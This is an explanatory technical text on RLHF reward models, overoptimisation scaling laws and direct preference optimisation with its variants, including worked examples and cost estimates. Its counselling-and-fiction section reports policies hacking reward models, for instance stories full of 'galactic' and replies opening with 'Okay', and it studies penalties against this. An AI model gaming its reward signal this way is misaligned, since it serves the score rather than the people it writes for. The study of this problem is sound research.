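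Language models judged these tests, and longer responses may have raised the scores. The English reward model scored the better of two concise responses higher 85 per cent of the time, but only 60 per cent when the worse response was longer. A reward model trained on the multilingual data was much less affected by length and did better on a reward-model benchmark, yet using it raised the Arena-Hard score only to 69.8.

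The dataset also underrepresents cases where people disagree. Wang and colleagues discarded outlying judgements and dropped pairs on which even the three closest annotators differed widely, partly because they considered such tasks too subjective. This filtering contributes to the high agreement they report, but it may also remove matters of taste, like the letter to the estranged brother. The responses come from 17 other models, not from the policy a new team wants to train.

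Free data also exists for some narrower tasks. LitBench, a creative-writing project published in 2026, offers prompts and a reward model trained on people's choices between stories. For counselling or other specialised work, a team may still have to pay experts.

### Overoptimisation

The reward model's score usually keeps rising as reinforcement learning continues. It is harder to check whether the responses keep improving, because that would take new human judgements at every stage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that expense by using a separate reward model in place of people.

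*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which were used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The study then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. It used either PPO or best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

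The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score closely:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

*R* is the improvement in gold score, and *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the gains diminish. Both coefficients differ between the two methods. This β is unrelated to the penalty weight in the RLHF objective.

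With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from best-of-*n* peaks at 1 when *d* is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 responses. At *d* = 4 the gain is back to zero, even though the proxy's score has kept rising.

Larger proxies did better. Under reinforcement learning, α barely changed with the proxy's size, but β shrank as proxies grew, so the peak was higher and further out. With α at 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak by about a third.

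More labels also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but going over the same data four times didn't. Larger policies gained less from optimisation against the proxy, but their gold scores peaked at about the same divergence as those of smaller policies.

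Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the trade-off between divergence and gold score. It had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. If this result held generally, a developer could drop the reference model and stop training sooner, but that would save only 16 GB in the memory table above.

Real labellers are less consistent than a gold reward model, so the coefficients won't carry over to human data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train without a reward model.

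### How much more data helps

In 2024 Hou and colleagues found that RLHF mostly doesn't improve with scale as pretraining does. In reinforcement learning with more than 200,000 prompts, scores on maths and coding rose quickly and then levelled off while the reward kept increasing. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4 per cent for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 per cent for one with 200 billion.

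The extra data in that experiment was prompts, which need no human labels. Extra training data for the reward model kept helping, at least in maths, where new questions helped more than additional answers to old ones. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reported an even worse result for prompts, with performance falling when the amount of newly collected training data rose from 10 per cent to 20 or 50 per cent.

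Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons. In their model it can't exceed:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here Δ is the average gain in true reward, σ is the spread of true rewards among possible responses, *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because optimisation amounts to picking the best of many candidates, and the best of 1,000 random draws is only slightly better than the best of 100.

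The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If *K* is small, extra labels do not help. If *K* is much larger than the logarithm of the dataset's size, further optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's errors. A developer should therefore increase the allowed divergence in proportion to that logarithm.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. A curve based on the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak gain, even when about a third of the labels were wrong. The plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula isn't settled. Growth in proportion to the number of comparisons fitted far worse.

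If the gain is proportional to the square root of log *M*, cutting a dataset from 100,000 comparisons to 50,000 reduces the gain by about 3 per cent. Cutting it from 100,000 to 10,000 reduces the gain by about 11 per cent and saves $90,000 at $1 per label. Nobody has confirmed these proportions with human labels or a full reinforcement learning run. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy.

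### Counselling and fiction in 2026

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) studied overoptimisation on two open-ended tasks, using reward models trained on real human preferences. In the first task, a 35-billion-parameter model played a counsellor replying to a patient, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In the second, the model wrote short stories, which the LitBench reward model scored. Each run had 200 steps, with 512 responses per step.

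Training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward score, while scores on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60 per cent. By the end of training, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

Their remedy, Dynalize, adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one penalty at a time to a list, such as one for asking several questions at once. A smaller model then checks every new response against the list, and the reward becomes:

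$$r_t(x, y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x, y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties that apply})$$

A response that triggers four penalties loses 2 points, a large deduction given that the average counselling score late in training was about 1. The system drops penalties that responses no longer trigger. It found 20 penalties in counselling and 15 in fiction.

| Benchmark | Training | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 150 to 200 | Step 200 |
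|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindEval, counselling (1 to 6) | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| EQ-Bench, creative writing (0 to 100) | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
| | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 |

Stopping early would recover much of the loss, but it requires a trustworthy outside benchmark. In counselling, the advantage of using the penalties was 0.43 at the last step and still 0.23 when the best checkpoints were compared.

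The language model that wrote the penalties also judged the results, with no human evaluation, though two other models agreed with it on counselling. The largest improvement was on a criterion that covers repetitive and formulaic language, which many of the penalties target. Late in training, the score on that criterion was 3.66 with penalties and 2.52 without, while the score for clinical accuracy was 3.73 with penalties and 3.54 without.

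Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the counselling reward model. They built about 15,000 new pairs in which the preferred response avoided the known bad habits, and added them to the roughly 30,000 original training examples. The new pairs needed no human labels. Accuracy on the test set rose only from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent, and the policy also exploited the retrained reward model, mostly through different habits.

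Penalties avoid retraining the reward model and restarting policy training, but they require a language model to check about 100,000 responses per run. These checks offset part of the savings from using a reward model instead of a language-model judge.

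## Direct preference optimisation, step by step

Penalties like those in Dynalize correct a reward model's mistakes after training has exposed them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning that relies on it. *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (2023) introduced the method, which is based on the idea that every policy is the ideal outcome of RLHF for some set of rewards. A developer can work out which rewards a policy implies and adjust the policy until those rewards fit the labellers' choices.

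### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

The derivation starts from the RLHF objective, which is the average reward minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. For one prompt *x*, the quantity to maximise is:

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[\, r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The policy that maximises it has an exact formula:

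$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The ideal policy π* multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the response's reward. The results no longer add up to 1, so the formula divides each by their total, *Z(x)*, called the partition function.

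To check that no other policy does better, substitute this formula into the objective, which then becomes:

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The policy affects only the second term. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the maximum is at π = π*.

Suppose the prompt about the estranged brother has only two possible responses, the short letter with a reward of 2 and the page of advice with a reward of 1, and the reference model gives each a 50 per cent chance. With β = 1, the ideal policy produces the letter 73 per cent of the time. This rises to 88 per cent with β = 0.5 and to over 99.99 per cent with β = 0.1. A small β lets the policy move a long way from the reference model for a modest gain in reward.

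In practice nobody can compute *Z(x)*, because it is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ responses of exactly 100 tokens. PPO gets round this by sampling responses and improving the policy gradually. DPO uses the formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

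This still contains *Z(x)*. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The term β log *Z(x)* is therefore the same for both, and it cancels:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

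What remains depends only on probabilities that a language model can compute for two known responses. DPO replaces the unknown π* with the policy in training, π_θ (θ, theta, stands for its parameters), and makes the labellers' choices as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

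This is the loss for training a reward model, with the reward model's score replaced by β log(π_θ/π_ref), the implicit reward. The implicit reward is positive for responses that training has made more likely than they were under the reference model, and negative for those it has made less likely.

In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same solution. The proof assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes the labellers correctly and that the pairs cover the possible responses well enough to determine the rewards. Most of DPO's known problems arise when the second assumption fails.

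### The gradient and the role of β

Writing *r̂* for the implicit reward, the gradient of the loss, which shows how it changes as the parameters change, is:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_l) - \hat r(x, y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss. In the right-hand bracket, one term pushes the chosen response's probability up and the other pushes the rejected response's probability down. The σ term weights both pushes by the probability, according to the implicit rewards, that a labeller would have made the opposite choice. At the start, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the weight is 0.5. The weight rises to 0.95 when the rejected response's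 implicit reward is 3 points higher than the chosen response's, and shrinks towards zero when the chosen response's is much higher.

β sets the penalty for drifting from the reference model in the RLHF objective, and it converts changes in log-probability into reward in the DPO loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* uses a default β of 0.1, so the policy has to change the log-probability gap between two responses by 10 to create a margin of 1. With a β of 0.5, it only has to change the gap by 2, so the weight on the pair shrinks sooner and the policy stays closer to its starting point.

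### A worked example

In this example, the labeller chose a 40-token letter to the brother and rejected a 60-token list of tips. The reference model gives the whole letter a natural log-probability of −50 and the whole list −52. The table compares two policies that training might produce, with β = 0.1.

| | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the letter | −50 | −48 | −53 |
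| Log-probability of the tips | −52 | −57 | −62 |
| Implicit reward of the letter | 0 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Implicit reward of the tips | 0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Predicted chance of choosing the letter | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Policy A is what a developer would hope for. The letter has become about 7 times more likely and the tips about 150 times less likely. Under policy B, the letter has become 20 times less likely, but the probability of the tips has fallen by an even larger factor, so the margin is the same, and so is the DPO loss.

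### The 2023 results

*Direct Preference Optimization* tested the method on four tasks:

| Task | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews (IMDb) | Sentiment classifier | Higher reward than PPO for the same KL divergence |
| Summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) | GPT-4 | 61% win rate against reference summaries, compared with 57% for PPO |
| Summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) | People | 58% preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's |
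| Single-turn dialogue (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) | GPT-4 | Beat the responses that labellers had chosen in the dataset |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail), with no further training | GPT-4 | Higher win rate than PPO |

The summarisation test is the most informative for open-ended work. DPO and PPO both learned from human preferences on the same task, so the comparison tests the algorithm rather than the source of the judgements. Human raters agreed with GPT-4 that DPO was better, but its lead was small, the models were small by later standards, and summarising is a much narrower task than giving advice or writing fiction. Later comparisons with well-tuned PPO have been less favourable to DPO.

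### What DPO saves

*Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) points out that DPO uses the same preference pairs as RLHF. Its savings are all in computing and engineering. The memory figures below use the same assumptions as the earlier comparison of PPO and GRPO, with networks of 8 billion parameters.

| | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | Yes | Yes |
| Reward model | Yes | No |
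| Value network | Yes | No |
| Sampling and scoring during training | Yes | No |
| Reference model | Yes | Yes |
| Memory for the networks | 288 GB | 144 GB |

DPO needs half as much memory as PPO. Most of that reduction comes from dropping the value network, since GRPO, which also drops it, needs only 160 GB. DPO's bigger advantage over GRPO is that it doesn't generate any responses during training.

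The RewardBench 2 figures allow a rough estimate of how much DPO saves. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model for one pass cost about $192. DPO trains a network of the same size on the same kind of data, and running the reference model on each pair adds about a third, for a total of roughly $256. The reward model and one PPO run together cost about $2,500. If the developer has also bought 100,000 human labels at $1 each, switching to DPO reduces the bill from about $102,500 to $100,300, or 2 per cent. With AI labels at $1,000 for the whole set, the same switch cuts the bill by almost two thirds. DPO is therefore most attractive to groups that already have cheap labels.

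These sums leave out staff time, where DPO probably saves more. PPO is hard to tune and tends to be unstable, while DPO runs much like supervised fine-tuning.

A developer who uses DPO also gives up a reward model's ability to score new responses. DPO learns only from the two responses in each pair. Developers can make the method online by sampling and labelling new pairs partway through training, but they must pay for sampling and labelling again.

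### Where the lost probability goes

Several groups noticed in 2024 that DPO often makes the chosen responses less likely, as Policy B does in the example. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement and investigated where the probability goes. They call the displacement benign if the probability goes to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse responses.

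Their simplest experiment used one prompt and one-token answers. The prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. They fine-tuned three small models on the preferred answers and then ran DPO. The preferred token's probability dropped in every case, by between 0.21 and 0.96. When Llama 3 8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" gained, which did no harm. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

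This happens because a language model has a vector for each token, and a token becomes likelier when its vector points the same way as the model's internal state. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves that state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The words have similar meanings, so the subtraction removes much of what their vectors share. The remaining direction may have little to do with refusal or denial, and moving along it can make a token with the opposite meaning likelier.

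For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle h_w, h_l \rangle - \lVert h_w \rVert^2$$

Here *h_w* and *h_l* are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point in the same direction. A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs, with scores differing between groups. Training on high-scoring pairs made the chosen responses much less likely, while training on low-scoring pairs made them more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict this effect.

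They then used DPO on two chat models with the sole aim of making them refuse more unsafe requests. For each request they sampled two responses from the model and had a classifier mark refusals as better. On more than 70 per cent of requests both responses were refusals, and many pairs therefore taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. After training, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent.

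Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores solved the problem, and keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response, also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less.

Filtering this strictly would be expensive with human labels. If a developer pays $1 per label and keeps 15 per cent of them, each usable label costs $6.67. The score depends on which response won, but a developer could calculate it for both outcomes before buying any labels and skip pairs that would score badly either way. Ordinary open-ended data may not need this filtering. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved general instruction-following in many models, which suggests that displacement there is often benign.

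Some decline in the likelihood of the chosen responses can also be expected, because developers often fine-tune the reference model on them first, which makes them unusually likely. Almost any movement away from the reference model then makes them less likely. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that win rates rose at first as the chosen responses became less likely, and fell only later. A falling likelihood is therefore weak evidence on its own that the model is getting worse.

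### Responses outside the data

The DPO loss doesn't directly constrain responses that appear in no pair. Rafailov and colleagues give a minimal example with three possible responses. One labeller prefers the first to the second, another prefers the reverse, and nobody has judged the third. The loss is lowest when the policy gives the first two equal probability, whether that is 50 per cent each or almost nothing each, with the rest going to the third.

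Contradictory labels on the same pair are rare if the developer buys only one label per pair. But Rafailov and colleagues saw a similar result in a small simulation with only one preference, and so no contradiction. They trained a simple network with DPO and two related methods, and all three moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

PPO has some protection against this because the policy samples its own responses during training. If it produces a strange one, the reward model scores it and the KL penalty applies to it, although the score may be wrong, as the stories full of "galactic" showed. DPO has no step that checks what the policy would now write. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes DPO's KL constraint as implicit for this reason, meaning that it holds at the ideal solution but doesn't restrain the policy on the way there.

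Their survey also describes a theoretical result on coverage, which is how well the data represents the responses a policy might give. To be guaranteed to find the best policy, an offline method such as DPO needs data that covers the responses of every possible policy, while online reinforcement learning needs to cover only those of the best one. No preference dataset covers every possible policy for an open-ended task such as writing a letter to an estranged brother, so the guarantee doesn't apply in open-ended domains. DPO can still work well there, but its derivation doesn't ensure that it will.

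### Length and overoptimisation

DPO can easily exaggerate a preference for longer responses. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so adding 0.02 to each token's log-probability adds 6 to the total for a 300-token response and 2 for a 100-token one. At β = 0.1, this raises the longer response's implicit reward by 0.4 more than the shorter one's. If labellers chose the longer response more often than not, the policy can fit many of their choices this way without learning anything else about what they prefer. Earlier work that Rafailov and colleagues cite found that DPO's responses kept getting longer during training after their win rate had stopped improving.

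Rafailov and colleagues measured how well length alone predicted the implicit reward. It predicted the reward better in smaller models and in those kept closer to the reference model, which suggests that a policy with little room to change learns the simplest features first. Penalising length changed the results but didn't prevent overoptimisation.

DPO can overoptimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses with seven values of β each. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those in the dataset. As the policies moved further from the reference model, win rates rose and then fell, much as in RLHF. With a low β, which constrains the policy only loosely, the best results came after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter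 model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest held up better.

Neither the DPO loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly predicted a model's win rate well. A developer therefore can't use them to decide when to stop training. Although DPO training doesn't require sampling, the developer still has to sample responses from several checkpoints and have a person or another model judge them.

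### Variants with different data and memory needs

Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to DPO, and the table compares four of the best known. The memory figures are for an 8-billion-parameter policy. The scores are length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates reported in *SimPO* by Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), who trained two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral with each method.

| Method | Human input | Memory | Base version | Instruct version |
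|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | – | 8.4% | 17.1% |
| DPO | Pairs | 144 GB | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| IPO | Pairs | 144 GB | 11.8% | 20.3% |
| KTO | Single good or bad marks | 144 GB | 13.1% | 24.5% |
| SimPO | Pairs | 128 GB | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| ORPO | Pairs | 128 GB | 14.7% | 24.5% |

The "human input" column shows what each method would require from labellers. In these experiments, language models or a reward model supplied all the labels, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the results. The scores compare algorithms trained on these cheap labels, and gaps of about a point are within the benchmark's noise.

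**IPO** (identity preference optimisation) keeps DPO's data and memory needs but changes the loss:

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

DPO's loss keeps shrinking as the margin grows, so it never stops pushing the two responses apart. With one label per pair, as in most of InstructGPT's data, a narrow preference looks the same as a certain one, and DPO can overfit to it. IPO instead sets a target for the gap. If τ (tau) is 0.1, the target is 5. Policies A and B both have a gap of 7, so IPO would pull them back without distinguishing between them. Razin and colleagues observed likelihood displacement with IPO too. Rafailov and colleagues found IPO less prone to overoptimisation than DPO, especially in their largest model.

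**KTO** (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) changes what labellers have to do. It learns from single responses that someone has marked as good or bad, with no need for a pair. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. The loss for each response is:

$$\ell(x, y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big(1 - \sigma(\hat r(x, y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\big(1 - \sigma(z_0 - \hat r(x, y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad} \end{cases}$$

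The reference point *z₀* is β times the policy's estimated KL divergence from the reference model. The weights λ_D and λ_U (lambda) let a developer compensate for having many more marks of one kind than of the other. Because KTO compares each response with *z₀* rather than with another response, it treats policies A and B differently. With *z₀* at 0.1 and both weights at 1, the loss on the letter is 0.48 under policy A and 0.60 under policy B.

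Ethayarajh and colleagues split pairs into separate good and bad examples and found that KTO matched or beat DPO in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. KTO still matched DPO after they removed up to 90 per cent of the good examples. In the *SimPO* comparison, KTO did slightly worse than DPO, so its advantage may depend on the data and settings.

A good or bad mark requires reading only one response. At the annotation rate used earlier, marking one 500-word reply to the brother prompt would cost about $1.17, while comparing two would cost $2.27. Marking both would cost $2.33, so replacing a comparison with two marks saves nothing. KTO saves money when the marks already exist, as with users' thumbs-up ratings, or when the model learns more than half as much from one mark as from one comparison. Separate marks also share a problem with absolute ratings, since labellers may have different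 standards for "good" and "bad".

KTO may also work without supervised fine-tuning first. In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) used DPO, IPO and KTO to train Mistral 7B, with and without that step. Without it, DPO and IPO did poorly on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 scores, while KTO did about as well as it did with fine-tuning. With fine-tuning, all three methods performed best when trained on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples from a dataset of 63,000 pairs. The labels in this dataset came from a language model, but if the result also held for human labels, a developer could spend far less on them.

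**SimPO** (simple preference optimisation) removes the reference model. In place of DPO's implicit reward it uses the average log-probability per token:

$$a(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}, \qquad \text{loss per pair} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[a(y_w) - a(y_l)] - \gamma\big)$$

The bars denote the number of tokens, *a(y)* is the average for response *y*, and γ (gamma) is the margin by which the chosen response should outscore the rejected one. Meng and colleagues got good results with β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5.

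Meng and colleagues wanted a training reward that matches how models generate text, which doesn't involve a reference model. Under policy A, the chosen letter has a clearly higher DPO implicit reward than the rejected tips, yet the tips have a higher average log-probability per token (−0.95 over 60 tokens, against −1.2 over the letter's 40). With β = 2 and γ = 1, the SimPO loss on this pair is 1.70, so training would still push the policy strongly towards the letter. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

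SimPO had the highest scores in the table, and human votes on Chatbot Arena offer some support for that result. A version of Gemma 2 9B trained with SimPO ranked 25th there, while the original model ranked 36th. The comparison didn't include a DPO version trained on the same data, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the choice of loss.

Dropping the reference model saves 70 to 140 GB of memory for a 70-billion-parameter policy, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). DPO users can also get much of this saving because their preference pairs are fixed. They can run the reference model over the data once, store its log-probabilities, and unload it before training. The guide also warns that a policy trained without a reference model is freer to drift or collapse, but Meng and colleagues report that a low learning rate and varied data kept the drift small.

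**ORPO** (odds ratio preference optimisation) also works without a reference model, and it combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. Its loss is:

$$-\log p_w - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{p_w}{1 - p_w} - \log \frac{p_l}{1 - p_l}\right)$$

Here *p_w* and *p_l* are the geometric averages of the token probabilities in the chosen and rejected responses, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. The first term is the ordinary imitation loss on the chosen response. It is 1.20 for the letter under policy A and 1.33 under policy B, so ORPO penalises the fall in likelihood, which DPO does not.

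The chosen responses also serve as examples to imitate, so a developer could in principle skip buying separate demonstrations like those InstructGPT's labellers wrote. The policy would then learn to write like the chosen response in each pair, so if both letters to the brother were poor, it would still imitate the better one.

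## Whether DPO matches RLHF on open-ended tasks

DPO narrowly beat PPO at summarising Reddit posts in 2023, but PPO did better in two larger comparisons in 2024. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues reported that PPO beat DPO in dialogue, safety and programming. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues found that PPO led by only 0.7 points on average, much less than a developer could gain by switching to better preference data.

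### PPO against DPO in 2024

For dialogue, Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on about 170,000 human comparisons that Anthropic collected to make models helpful and harmless. They scored the results with a reward model not used in training and had GPT-4 compare PPO's responses directly with DPO's.

| Method | Outside reward score | GPT-4 preferred PPO | Tie | GPT-4 preferred this method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
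| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.532 | – | – | – |
| DPO | 0.611 | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 36% | 36% | 28% |
| PPO | 0.718 | – | – | – |

In each round of iterative DPO, the latest model writes new responses, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains the model on the new pairs. This closed about 63 per cent of the gap between DPO and PPO in the outside score, which suggests that much of DPO's deficit came from learning from old responses.

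The safety experiment shows that DPO can do poorly when the responses in its training data differ from the model's own. Xu and colleagues took a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on general instructions and trained it on a dataset of safety comparisons whose responses were quite different from its own. After DPO, 55.4 per cent of the model's responses were safe, compared with 99.5 per cent after PPO. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe responses first raised DPO's figure to 71.8 per cent, and dropping the pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8 per cent. Iterative DPO reached 99.7 per cent after two rounds, but its responses were much less helpful than PPO's.

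PPO needed careful tuning on some tasks. In programming, a basic version cut the pass rate on introductory problems from 38.6 to 18.0 per cent. Larger batches and two other changes raised it to 44.4 per cent. In dialogue, the same changes raised the outside score only from 0.706 to 0.718, and even basic PPO beat DPO.

Ivison and colleagues consider the preference data more important. They trained Tülu 2 13B with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets and tested it on 11 benchmarks, where the starting model averaged 56.8. After DPO, the average ranged from 51.5 with Chatbot Arena votes to 61.0 with UltraFeedback, the dataset labelled by a language model. The Chatbot Arena votes made the model much less safe.

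They then ran PPO on five of the datasets, with reward models trained on the same pairs that DPO used. PPO had the higher average on all five, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. Training DPO on UltraFeedback instead of Anthropic's human comparisons raised its average by 3.2 points, more than four times PPO's average lead.

Most of the 11 benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, coding or safety, so the overall average is a poor measure of performance on advice or conversation. PPO's biggest gains were in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3), while truthfulness fell by 2.5. On AlpacaEval 2, the most open-ended benchmark, PPO led by 3.4 points.

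### How fresh the responses need to be

PPO and DPO use different losses and different training data. PPO learns online, from responses the current policy has just generated, while ordinary DPO learns offline, from a fixed set. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of these two differences by varying how recently the responses used for DPO had been generated.

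The experiments trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A copy of the model being trained wrote several responses to each prompt, and Athene-RM-8B, a publicly available reward model, scored them. DPO then trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as a pair. In offline DPO, the copy never changed. In online DPO, it was updated to match the model at every training step, and in semi-online DPO, every 5 or 10 steps. GRPO ran fully online and learned from all the scores.

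Each run lasted up to 1,500 steps. GPT-4 Turbo (the November 2023 version) and GPT-4o judged the results separately. The AlpacaEval figures are length-corrected win rates.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
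| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved between a quarter and just under half of online DPO's improvement, depending on the benchmark and judge. Both used the same loss function and reward model, so the difference came from offline DPO's use of older responses. Online DPO beat GRPO in three of the four comparisons and did worse in the fourth, so DPO's loss function doesn't seem to explain offline DPO's smaller improvement.

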